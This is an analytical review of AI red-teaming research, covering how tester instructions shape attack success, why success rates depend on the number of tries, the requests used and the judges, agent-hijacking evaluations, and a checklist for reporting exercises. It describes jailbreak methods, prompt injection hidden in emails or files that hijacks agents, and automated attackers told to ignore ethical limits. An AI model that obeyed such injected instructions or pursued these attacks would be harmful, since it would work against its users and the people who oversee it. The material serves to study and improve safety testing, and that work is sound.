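At the Chinese social media company, each tester had an assigned list of keywords, which largely determined what the team could find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* examines whether instructions have this sort of influence more generally. Michael Feffer, Alice Qian, Anusha Sinha and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, Cornell Tech and Google, first compared the instructions in 228 published exercises and methods. They then ran an experiment that varied the instructions but kept the attacker, method and judge the same.

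Feffer, Sinha and a third author, Hoda Heidari, also worked on the 2024 review of public exercises and the Software Engineering Institute's 2025 report. The study is therefore not an independent check on those critics, although its results could still have contradicted their views.

### What the instructions looked like

Feffer, Qian and colleagues began with works from three earlier reviews (Feffer et al., Lin et al. and Sinha et al.). They searched four research sites for "red-teaming" and "automated red-teaming", followed references, and stopped when more searching added little. They dropped works on other fields, such as cybersecurity, and attacks that use neither prompts nor extra training, since these have no instructions to compare. This left 38 works on human testing and 190 on automated methods.

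Three of the researchers read overlapping parts of the collection, noted how the instructions differed and merged their notes into a list of thirteen dimensions. They also asked ChatGPT's research tool for a comparison. Its answer influenced an early draft of the list, but the researchers say they checked every entry against the original works.

| Dimension | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
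| Subject | Find anything harmful | Find failures in one area, such as medicine |
| Length | One line | Several hundred words of rules and strategies |
| Examples | None | Complete attacks to imitate |
| Definitions of harm | No explanation of what counts | Criteria for each category of harm |
| Expertise | No requirement | Licensed professionals or security specialists |
| Target and access | A chatbot, through its chat window | A working AI agent, through a programming interface |
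| Conduct | A list of forbidden actions | An order to ignore ethical limits |
| Role | Write prompts only | Separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no label after the attack | A score that guides the next attempt |
| Format | Free-form reports | A required template |
| Time and resources | Thirty minutes | Two weeks |
| Timing | Everyone together at an event | Each tester alone, at any hour |
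| Incentives | Pay or prize money | An appeal to help make AI safer |

Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may have almost nothing in common on this list. But the list makes comparable exercises seem more different than they are, because it combines instructions for people with instructions for AI models. Organisers often tell people what they must not do, such as delete a client's data. Developers of automated attackers often tell the AI to ignore ethics, because its safety training might otherwise make it refuse.

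The instructions differ in length for a similar reason. A mixed group of people needs rules that everyone can follow, whereas a model already trained to attack needs hardly any explanation. In DeepMind's test of Gopher, one instruction was a single line introducing a list of questions.

The human exercises still differ a good deal from one another. One Korean study paid participants $38, while a cybersecurity study paid professionals $2,000 for ten hours. An appendix labels 26 of the human exercises by how widely testers were supposed to look. Organisers named specific categories of harm in 21 of them and left the search open in only five.

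That is roughly the reverse of the six public exercises in the 2024 review, where broad goals were more common. All but two of the 21 works date from 2024 or later, so organisers may have become more precise. Exercises on a narrow subject may also be more likely to become research papers.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers could not make a clear prediction from earlier work. Very specific instructions might confine testers to a few risks and strategies, but very broad ones might give them too little to work with. Findings from studies of creativity are also mixed. Telling people to "be creative" can help them produce ideas, but the effect depends on the rest of the instructions.

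The experiment had six steps:

1. The researchers chose five templates, which were real instructions that organisations had given to human testers.
2. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each template for three types of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and "autonomy harm", which means restricting people's ability to make decisions or control their identity and work.
3. It wrote each version at three levels of specificity. For physical harm, the least specific version named physical harm in general, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific version also gave the manufacture of the poison ricin as an example. Five templates, three harms and three levels made 45 sets of instructions.
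4. The same model followed each set to write 100 attack prompts. The first versions didn't work well enough, so the researchers used a standard automated procedure to refine them.
5. The researchers aimed each group of 100 at five open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download. This made 22,500 attacks.
6. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rated the replies from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

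Some replies were unusable, which left 20,812 results. The targets were three Mistral models, a compressed version of GLM-5.2, and GLM-4.7-Flash itself. The researchers asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models but received no answer, so they did not test those models.

The templates came from Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study, Meta's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue project, the South Korean university KAIST, a study involving the AI security company Gray Swan, and a competition connected with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

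| Template | Original task | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Get a chatbot to say harmful things | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | Get a chatbot to use offensive language | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST | Get a chatbot to repeat a Korean stereotype | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan | Find security holes in computer systems | 159 | No | No |
| UK AISI | Make AI agents misbehave | 373 | Yes | Yes |

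The researchers controlled the type of harm and the level of specificity, but did not control length, examples or definitions in the same way. They sorted the 45 rewritten sets into thirds by length and recorded whether the original template contained examples or definitions.

To estimate the effect of each property, they used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that here predicts whether an attack will succeed. In words, its equation is:

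*log-odds of success = baseline + specificity + length + examples + definitions + adjustments for the target model, the type of harm and the template*

The equation uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20 per cent success rate means odds of one to four. The adjustments allow each target, harm and template to have its own typical success rate. If nearly every attempt against one target succeeds, the equation attributes this to the target and not to the instructions. To test a property, the researchers removed it from the equation and measured how much worse the equation fitted the results.

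### What the researchers found

About 17 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, for each kind of instruction.

| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least specific | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Middle level | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Most specific | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Short | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
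| Medium length | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Long | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| With examples | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Without examples | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| With definitions | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Without definitions | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 | 18.7 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point either side of the figures in the last column, and between one and just over two points for the separate harms.

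The effects of all four properties were statistically significant. If a property had no effect, a result this strong would occur less than once in a thousand times for specificity, length or examples, and about four times in a hundred for definitions. The evidence was strongest for length, but success rates differed most between instructions with and without examples, by 7.3 points.

On average, the least and most specific instructions both led to more success than those in the middle, but only psychological harm followed this pattern. For the other two harms, success fell each time the instructions became more specific.

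The effect of more specific instructions also depended on the target model. For attacks on GLM-5.2 involving physical harm, the success rate fell from 13.9 per cent with the least specific instructions to about 5 per cent with the others. Feffer, Qian and colleagues think that naming a closely guarded subject such as ricin makes a model refuse, while a broader request may succeed. But on Mistral-Small, the success rate of the same type of attack rose from 11.5 to 15.7 per cent as the instructions became more specific, so an organiser can't assume that vague instructions will produce more successful attacks.

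Short and long instructions did better than medium ones overall, but for physical harm, the success rate simply rose with length. Long instructions had the highest overall success rate, though short ones did best after adjusting for other differences. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful background, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. They support this with a few example attacks, which they call suggestive.

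Examples made little difference for psychological harm, and definitions made almost none for physical harm. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

### How large the effects were

Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that the type of harm named in the instructions affects success nearly as much as the choice of target model. In their equation, a typical difference between harms multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical difference between target models multiplies them by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17 per cent, the difference between harms would raise it to roughly 20 per cent, and the difference between target models to roughly 21 per cent.

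This comparison depends on which targets the researchers chose. When they added a frontier model (one of the most advanced available), the typical difference between targets grew to a factor of about 5.7. The choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model only if the models are about equally easy to attack, as these five were.

By the study's measure, the four instruction properties together explain about 6 per cent of the variation in results. Adding the differences between targets, harms and templates raises this to about 10 per cent. Whether a particular attack worked depended mostly on other factors, such as the wording of the individual prompt.

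Even so, a few percentage points can matter. If a company's result rose from 14 to 22 per cent between two tests, it might conclude that its new model was less safe, when the rise came only from examples it had added to the testers' instructions.

### The frontier model replication

The researchers repeated the experiment in two ways with a closed frontier model, which they have not yet named. In one, they added the model as a target for the original attacks, and fewer attacks succeeded against it than against the open models. When they analysed all six targets together, all four properties remained significant and had effects in the same direction as before.

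This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because 83 per cent of the combined results came from the original five targets. When the researchers analysed the frontier model separately, specificity, examples and definitions were still significant, the first two only just, but length, which had the strongest evidence in the main experiment, was not.

In the other repeat, the frontier model rewrote the templates and wrote the attacks. The analysis covers 15,807 attacks on the three Mistral models and the frontier model itself. More attacks succeeded, and specificity and length again had significant effects. Short and long instructions did about equally well, and both did better than medium ones.

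The effects of examples and definitions were not statistically significant under the researchers' original equation, but both became highly significant when the researchers removed its adjustment for templates. They removed it because either all versions of a template had examples or none did, which made it hard to separate the effect of examples from the effect of the template.

Removing the adjustment doesn't solve that problem, because differences that may come from other features of the templates are then counted as effects of examples and definitions. Those other differences were also larger in this repeat, where the leftover variation between templates was about ten times that in the main experiment. The repeat supports the finding on specificity and, to some extent, the one on length, but adds little support for those on examples and definitions.

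### Entangled causes

Only two of the five templates have examples (AISI's and Anthropic's), and two have definitions (AISI's and Meta's). Because AISI's template is in both groups, the gap between their average success rates comes from the difference between Anthropic's template and Meta's. If each template supplied about the same number of valid attacks, the published averages imply that Anthropic's had a success rate roughly 13 percentage points higher than Meta's.

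Those two texts differ in many ways besides their examples and definitions. Anthropic encouraged its workers to be creative and raise sensitive topics, while Meta told its workers to avoid openly offensive words and keep messages to 30 words or fewer. An AI attacker that followed Meta's rules might do worse because of these limits, even if definitions of harm had no effect.

Length also depends on the template. KAIST's original is by far the shortest and AISI's by far the longest, while the other three are within about 30 words of one another. Comparing short, medium and long instructions therefore partly means comparing KAIST and AISI with the other three. Feffer, Qian and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and describe their evidence on length, examples and definitions as observational. A better test would take one template and add or remove only the examples.

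The evidence on specificity is stronger because the researchers set the level themselves for every template. But they used only one series of subjects for each harm, so the subject changed along with the level. For autonomy harm, which involves controlling someone's decisions, the middle version concerned the misuse of copyrighted work and other intellectual property, and the most specific one asked for a long passage from a novel. Success may have fallen because models are better at refusing to copy books, rather than because the instructions were more specific. Testing several subjects at each level would help separate these explanations.

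The statistics also make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers tried 100 prompts from each set of instructions on five models, producing 500 attacks per set. Those attacks share the wording of their instructions, so a poorly written set could weaken all of them. The equation doesn't adjust for individual sets, and the published intervals are about as wide as they would be if every attack were independent. For examples and definitions, the number of independent cases is closer to five than to 20,812.

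Feffer, Qian and colleagues wanted to know how large the effect of instructions is and which features cause it. They call the existence of some effect "close to a foregone conclusion", because even meaningless changes in formatting can alter what a language model writes. Their experiment gives a reasonable first estimate of the effect's size for these models, but weaker evidence about its causes.

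### From AI attackers to human testers

In psychology, a framing effect occurs when people respond differently to the same facts presented in different ways. Patients may feel better about an operation that 90 per cent survive than about one that kills 10 per cent. The changes in specificity don't fit this definition well, because they alter what the attacker has to look for. Changes in length or examples fit better, if the task stays the same.

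A larger difficulty is that no people took part. The researchers gave an AI model templates written for humans because instructions for automated attackers are tied so closely to particular software that it is hard to change one feature at a time. Some of the model's prompts about psychological harm were just statements from a person in distress. One prompt contained a sentence about expert judges that seems to come from AISI's competition rules, a mistake a human tester would be unlikely to make.

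Research on AI models as substitutes for human participants gives mixed support for applying the results to people. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared models with people in the same survey experiment, which asked them to judge the accuracy of information. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not reliably reproduce their size. If the same is true of red teaming, human testers might also do better with examples, but the gain may not be 7.3 points.

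Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, are more sceptical. They found that when a small change in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, human and AI answers differed notably. This is a particular concern for an experiment about wording. Feffer, Qian and colleagues agree that simulations can't replace research with people, and hope their study will encourage such research.

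The results apply more directly to automated red teaming, where the attackers are also AI models. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) offers separate evidence that presentation matters there, since giving an automated attacker a persona increased its success rate.

Some evidence also comes from human testers, although it concerns what they attack and not how often they succeed. In January 2024, Google DeepMind and Google researchers gave 225 testers detailed instructions assembled by a program (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024, *STAR*). Each instruction named a rule for the tester to make a chatbot break and gave details such as how aggressively to try and, for some rules, which demographic group to target. The testers produced 8,360 conversations.

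The researchers then combined a sample of these conversations with others from Anthropic's 2022 study, the 2023 DEF CON event and real users who had reported bad replies, and grouped them all by subject.

| Subject | STAR | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | Real users' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 1,013 | 140 | 45 | 65 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 7 | 359 | 70 |
| Advice and recommendations | 52 | 20 | 16 | 954 |
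| Image analysis and software | 0 | 1 | 11 | 426 |
| All conversations in the sample | 3,976 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,165 |

Testers mostly attacked what the organisers had asked them to attack. STAR's instructions covered hate speech and stereotypes, and about a quarter of its conversations were about gender and race bias. DEF CON had a "bad math" challenge, which produced almost all the red-team conversations about mathematics. Testers in all three exercises produced very few conversations about ordinary advice or software, although these were the most common subjects of the users' reports.

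This wasn't a controlled experiment either. The three exercises used different people, models, pay and rules, and any of these differences could have affected which subjects people chose. Still, it would be hard to explain the cluster of mathematics conversations at DEF CON without the mathematics challenge participants were given.

These conversations support a useful point in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. If DEF CON visitors had found no faulty software advice, that would have been almost no evidence that the models gave none.

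### The case for publishing instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues argue that instructions are part of a test's method, so organisers should disclose them. In practice, some researchers publish the full text, some withhold it to prevent misuse, and others report red teaming without describing the instructions.

A high attack success rate shows a weakness whatever the testers were told to do, so the researchers go too far in calling a rate "uninterpretable" without the instructions. Their argument applies better to a low rate, because the instructions may have led testers towards subjects the model was good at refusing.

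Disclosure would also make it harder to manipulate a result. Rewriting instructions takes almost no effort, so a company that wanted its model to look safe could try several versions and report only the test with the fewest successful attacks. Automation doesn't remove this possibility, because somebody still has to tell the attacking model what to look for.

The main objection to publishing detailed instructions is that they may help people who want to cause harm. A list of the steps an expert should check when testing for biological weapons could be useful to someone trying to build one. For such cases, Feffer, Qian and colleagues suggest that organisers describe their instructions using the thirteen dimensions instead of publishing them word for word. The description could state, for example, that testers were biologists, worked from written definitions and received no sample attacks.

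Their own study suggests that researchers can often separate instructions from attacks when they publish. It reproduces all five templates and includes the 45 rewritten sets in the supplement. The researchers share the full collection of attacks and replies only on request, with other researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. However, outsiders can't repeat the frontier model tests until the researchers name the model, which they promise to do on formal publication.

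In July 2024, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggested that organisations document the instructions they give to AI red-teamers. An organisation could follow this advice by keeping a private file, which would help its staff and any auditor with access, but not the public.

A short public description would take little extra work. The Chinese government project that tested for restricted terms might have good reason to keep its list secret, but it could still disclose that the tester worked from a list, who had compiled it, and whether the tester was free to look for anything else.

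## Whether results from different exercises can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for concluding from attack success rates that one model is less safe than another. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. Even if two organisers publish their instructions in full, a rate of 65 per cent in one exercise and 40 per cent in the other doesn't show that the first model is less safe unless both conditions are met.

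All six researchers work for Microsoft. They are more moderate here than in an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), which argued that people generally should not compare success rates across time, settings or systems.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years. That figure is an estimate of the chance that a patient in the wider population would survive for three years on the treatment. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Two-year survival on one treatment is not comparable with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part.

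In red teaming, the attack success rate is the estimate. The estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, which depends on what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker can do. Chouldechova and colleagues put these three things into a probabilistic threat model, written *M = (s, D, C)*:

- ***s*** is the success criterion, a rule that always gives the right verdict on whether a reply is the unwanted behaviour.
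- ***D*** is the range of harmful requests that the organisers care about, and how likely each one is.
- ***C*** is the conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge, access and resources.

For a single reply to an unaltered request, the quantity is:

*α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D*

Here *P* is a request, *L(P)* is the model's reply, and *s* equals 1 if the reply counts as a success. So α is the chance that a randomly chosen request gets a harmful reply.

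Testers can't observe α directly, so they use a limited list of requests in place of *D* and a judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another AI model, in place of *s*. Measurement validity is the extent to which these substitutes measure what the organisers meant to measure. The definition of an unsafe reply also has to be sensible. An organiser who defined it as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" could measure it perfectly but would learn nothing about safety.

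### How many tries count

Take an invented attack that has a 1 per cent chance of success on every try, whatever the request, with each try independent of the others. If testers count every try separately, the success rate is 1 per cent. If they make 50 tries at each request and count the request when at least one try works, the rate is about 39 per cent:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39*

The attack and the model are the same in both cases. The second figure estimates a different quantity, the chance that any of *n* replies is harmful:

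*α = Pr[ max s(L(P)ₖ; P) = 1 ], for k = 1 to n*

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a jailbreaking paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new method and 31 per cent for an established one. The new method varied the settings that control how a model picks its words. It collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge. The established method got one reply per request. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 candidate prompts that the established method produces as it searches.

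They reran the experiment with 49 replies at each randomness setting. On the larger of two chat models, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20 per cent except at the most random settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough for someone who can keep trying. On the smaller model, the single-reply rate rose more clearly with randomness, so the settings themselves had some effect there.

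Repeated attempts may also explain much of the success of elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each allowed about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of unaltered requests, each tried once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to one of the same models 50 times each, with the model's output set to be very random, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded. The best jailbreak scored 88 per cent on that model, and many scored below 60. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate.

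The number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that puts it in a fictional scene. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64 per cent to 32. When they limited both attacks to five replies per request, the fictional scene led by 66 per cent to 16. The change also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

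Readers can't use the formula to convert a published one-try rate into a many-try rate, because requests differ in difficulty. If each of 100 requests has a 1 per cent chance of success per try, about 39 will succeed within 50 tries. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average per try is still 1 per cent, but only one request will succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one try, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. The formula would give 38 per cent for ten tries and 99 per cent for 100.

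Tries may also depend on one another, because an attacker can learn from each failure or send almost the same prompt again. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, therefore recommends that testers choose in advance which numbers of tries to test and report the result for each.

### How tries are combined

Testers must also decide how to combine several results for one request into a verdict. In another invented example, they try each of two attacks once on each of ten requests. The first attack works on requests 1 to 5 and the second on requests 4 to 7.

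| Rule | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every try | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Use only the better attack | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| At least one attack must work | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Both attacks must work | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Each rule suits a different question. A company worried about a determined attacker needs to know whether any attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead requires every try to succeed, to measure an attack's reliability. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns against reporting only the best version of an attack, because a company that defends against that version may leave other requests exposed, such as requests 6 and 7 here.

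A metric's label doesn't reliably show how it was calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some researchers use "Top-1" for the rule that at least one attack must work, while others use it for the success rate of the best single attack. They often couldn't tell from a paper or its published code which rule the researchers had used.

### Which requests the testers use

A list of "harmful" requests may include harmless ones. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage rules, and reported that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's rules and judged that complying with one would clearly break them, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden,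 so a model that answered "yes" had not done it. The adult category included a request for tips on using dating apps. Answers to such requests count as successful attacks and raise the success rate, even though they don't show any danger.

Comparing how often a model obeys requests in different categories is risky even when all the requests are harmful, because nobody has matched the categories for difficulty. One category might contain crude requests that any model refuses, while another contains subtle ones. The comparison would make more sense if testers drew the requests from real use, since the rates would then show which kind of harmful request the model obeys more often in practice.

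Attacks also go out of date. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "hijacking", in which instructions hidden in an email or file make an agent do something its user never asked for. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while attacks that testers developed for this model succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had not used during development. A company that ran only the old attacks on an old model and a new one would be testing both in the same way, but could badly overestimate how much the new model had improved.

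Using the same procedure twice therefore does not guarantee a valid comparison, and a comparison can be valid even when the procedures differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where testers need different requests in English and French but can apply one definition of toxicity to both.

### Who or what judges success

Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss real successes, and they count failures as successes. If *TPR* is the share of real successes that a judge recognises and *FPR* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the average reported rate for single tries is:

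*expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)*

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge that classifies about 80 per cent of each model's replies correctly. The judge could still report harmful-reply rates of 46 per cent for one model and 60 per cent for the other. This would happen if it flagged 76 per cent of the first model's harmful replies and 16 per cent of its harmless ones, but 90 per cent of the second model's harmful replies and 30 per cent of its harmless ones. The second model would seem less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two.

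Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They translated requests into less common languages, tried them on three models and translated the replies back. A keyword judge, which checked only for phrases of refusal, counted 96 per cent of the replies as successes. An AI judge instructed to look for specific, convincing answers counted 2.7 per cent. In 31 of 50 selected replies from one model, the model had merely translated the request back into English. The researchers didn't check the AI judge independently, so the true rate may not be 2.7 per cent, but the keyword judge was plainly measuring something other than harmful help.

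Allowing more tries per request also makes false alarms more common. A judge that mistakes 1 per cent of failed tries for successes, independently each time, would report success on about 39 per cent of requests after 50 tries (1 − 0.99^50), even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with human labels on more than 6,000 replies and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. False alarms especially inflated the measured success rates of attacks that relied on many tries. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had marked as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so AI judges probably do better on an ordinary mix of replies.

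### Harmful and harmless differences

Whether a difference between two exercises does any harm depends on what people conclude from the results.

| Difference | Conclusion it undermines | When it does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | One model or attack is better than another | One exercise imitates a casual user and the other a persistent attacker |
| Requests | One model is safer overall | Each exercise covers a different danger |
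| Access | One company's safeguards are stronger | One tests a model people can download and the other a chat product |
| Judge | Almost any ranking by success rate | Each judge applies the same definition about equally well |

Many of the differences that Feffer and colleagues found are harmless by this standard, including the unequal time and access that Anthropic's crowdworkers and biosecurity experts had. Treating the two groups' results as measurements of the same thing would be harmful. Differences in reporting are harder to excuse, because readers can't tell whether a comparison is fair without knowing how many tries were made and who or what judged the results.

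Journalists sometimes compare figures that measure different things. A VentureBeat table on models' defences against prompt injection lists a prevention rate of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, an attack success rate of about 20 per cent for GPT-5, taken from Fujitsu, and an "instruction hierarchy" score of 0.86 for two other OpenAI models. These figures can't show that attacks on GPT-5 are five times as likely to succeed, as a reader who subtracts 96 from 100 might conclude. Rates can also vary widely for a single model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but that their success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th try when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

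A better comparison uses one benchmark and the same number of tries. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates within 15 tries of 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, but readers can see what they are comparing.

The same results include an unequal comparison that is still informative. A single try against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, a higher rate than 15 tries achieved against Opus 5. Extra tries cannot lower the chance of at least one success, so the comparison favoured Sol, which still did worse. Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be compared only when they measure comparable quantities. That condition is too strict if it rules out cases like this one, where readers know which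 model the mismatch favours.

### Discovery without comparable rates

Many red-teamers would say they were never trying to produce comparable rates. One of the eight lessons in Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* is that red teaming "is not safety benchmarking". Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they cover only harms that somebody has already defined. To find out whether a model could run a telephone scam, Microsoft's red team jailbroke it and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The test showed that such a scam was possible, which didn't require a success rate.

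Chouldechova and colleagues apply their argument mainly to exercises that produce success rates. They agree that red teaming can be valuable as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible.

The reply does not hold when someone uses the exercise to claim that a model has improved or is safer than a rival. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of red teaming and fixes. If testers find fewer failures in a later round of such a process, the model may be safer, or the testers may have had less time or run out of ideas. To tell which, the company needs a test that is comparable across rounds. It also needs new attacks, in case the fixes stopped only the old ones.

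Some failures can also be found only by counting. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that mentioned people, such as a secretary and a boss, without giving their sex. A single picture of a male boss wouldn't show bias, so the team generated 50 images from each prompt and recorded the gender of the people in them.

One exercise can both discover attacks and compare models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, and attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others. Because participants had the same kinds of task, those differences are a better comparison of the models than figures from 13 separate exercises would be, provided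 that participants tried about equally hard against each model.

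## Common questions for reports, applied to recent exercises

To compare two exercises, a reader needs to know who the testers were, what they tested and what they counted as success. Public reports often left some of this out, so Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review included a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

### The question bank

The list has fourteen main questions, most of them with follow-ups.

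| Phase | Subject | What the organisers should state |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Target artifact | Its version, existing safeguards, stage of development and any conditions of release |
| Before | Threat model | Whether they want to illustrate a few weaknesses, look for a broad range or assess one in particular |
| Before | Specific weakness | How and why they chose it, and how much risk they would accept |
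| Before | Success criteria | What they will compare the result with, and whether others could repeat the exercise |
| Before | Team composition | How they chose the testers, the mix of backgrounds, experts, insiders and outsiders, and likely blind spots and incentives |
| During | Resources | Time limits and computing power, and whether these resemble a real adversary's |
| During | Instructions | What they tell the testers |
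| During | Access | How the testers can reach the model |
| During | Methods | What the testers may do |
| During | Automated tools | Which tools the testers have, why, and how they will use them |
| After | Reports | What reports exist, who can read them and when, and the reasons for withholding any details |
| After | Resources used | Time, computing power, money and expert help |
| After | Success | How the exercise did by the criteria set beforehand |
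| After | Mitigation | The proposed fixes, who is responsible for them, and how anyone will check that they work |

The order matters. An organiser who writes down the success criteria before the testing starts can't easily choose them later to suit the result.

Some of the questions suit narrow exercises better than broad ones. An organiser who wants testers to look for anything harmful can't name a specific weakness in advance, or say how much of it would be acceptable. The list has no explicit question about how many attempts testers make at each goal, or about the accuracy of the person or program that judges the replies. Two organisers could answer all fourteen questions and still publish attack success rates that aren't comparable.

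### The minimum for a report

Feffer and colleagues also name four things that every report should contain. Each corresponds to an inconsistency in the exercises they reviewed.

1. **The resources the exercise used.** Some organisers had given the length of one task and others a span of months, and none had given full costs.
2. **Whether the exercise succeeded by goals and measures set in advance.** Many goals were as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour, and Anthropic's two exercises judged success in incompatible ways.
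3. **The fixes that followed.** Outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had dealt with the problems its testers found.
4. **Any other relevant or later evaluation of the same target.** The developers in all six public cases had evaluated their models in other ways, but followed no common standard when they did so.

They expect fuller reports to inform the public, help outside groups run their own tests, and let users work out whether an exercise covered their planned use of a model.

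The minimum is too small for those purposes. A report could include all four items without identifying the target artifact, the testers or the threat model, and differences in these are among those that Feffer and colleagues criticise most. It could also omit risks that the testers knew they had not tested, although the review recommends elsewhere that organisers disclose these. The question bank, however, has no separate question about other evaluations, which are part of the minimum. It would therefore be better to use the two lists together.

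### Later use of the questions

Feffer and colleagues called their questions a starting point and "not finalized guidelines". They had not evaluated the questions and left that to future research, along with improving them and writing a rubric for scoring exercises.

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) recommends the question bank as a framework for future exercises and says that its own threat model and classification of attacks answer some of the questions. They can answer only the general ones. A classification of attacks may help an organiser describe a threat model, but only the organiser knows how long the testers worked or who has to fix what they found.

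In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment on one question from the list, the one about instructions. They found that success rates varied with the instructions, which is a reason to keep that question. They also point out that organisers of in-person events may explain the task further in conversation and that final reports may not record this, so even a careful written answer could be incomplete.

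Ren and colleagues sorted what their interviewees in China did into pre-activity, during-activity and post-activity work. These are the same three phases, but the division is obvious enough that they may have arrived at it independently.

None of these studies tests whether the questions lead to better exercises or clearer reports. A simple first test would be to give several readers the same reports and check whether they agree on which questions each report answers. A more demanding test would be to compare exercises whose organisers used the questions with exercises whose organisers didn't.

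Answering the questions could also become a formality. Ren and colleagues, drawing on research about organisations, warn that when people can't easily tell whether a safety practice works, they may put their effort into following the procedure instead of finding problems. An organiser could truthfully answer every question about a weak test, but if the answers were public, readers would at least see who did the testing and how long they spent on it.

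### What CSET would add

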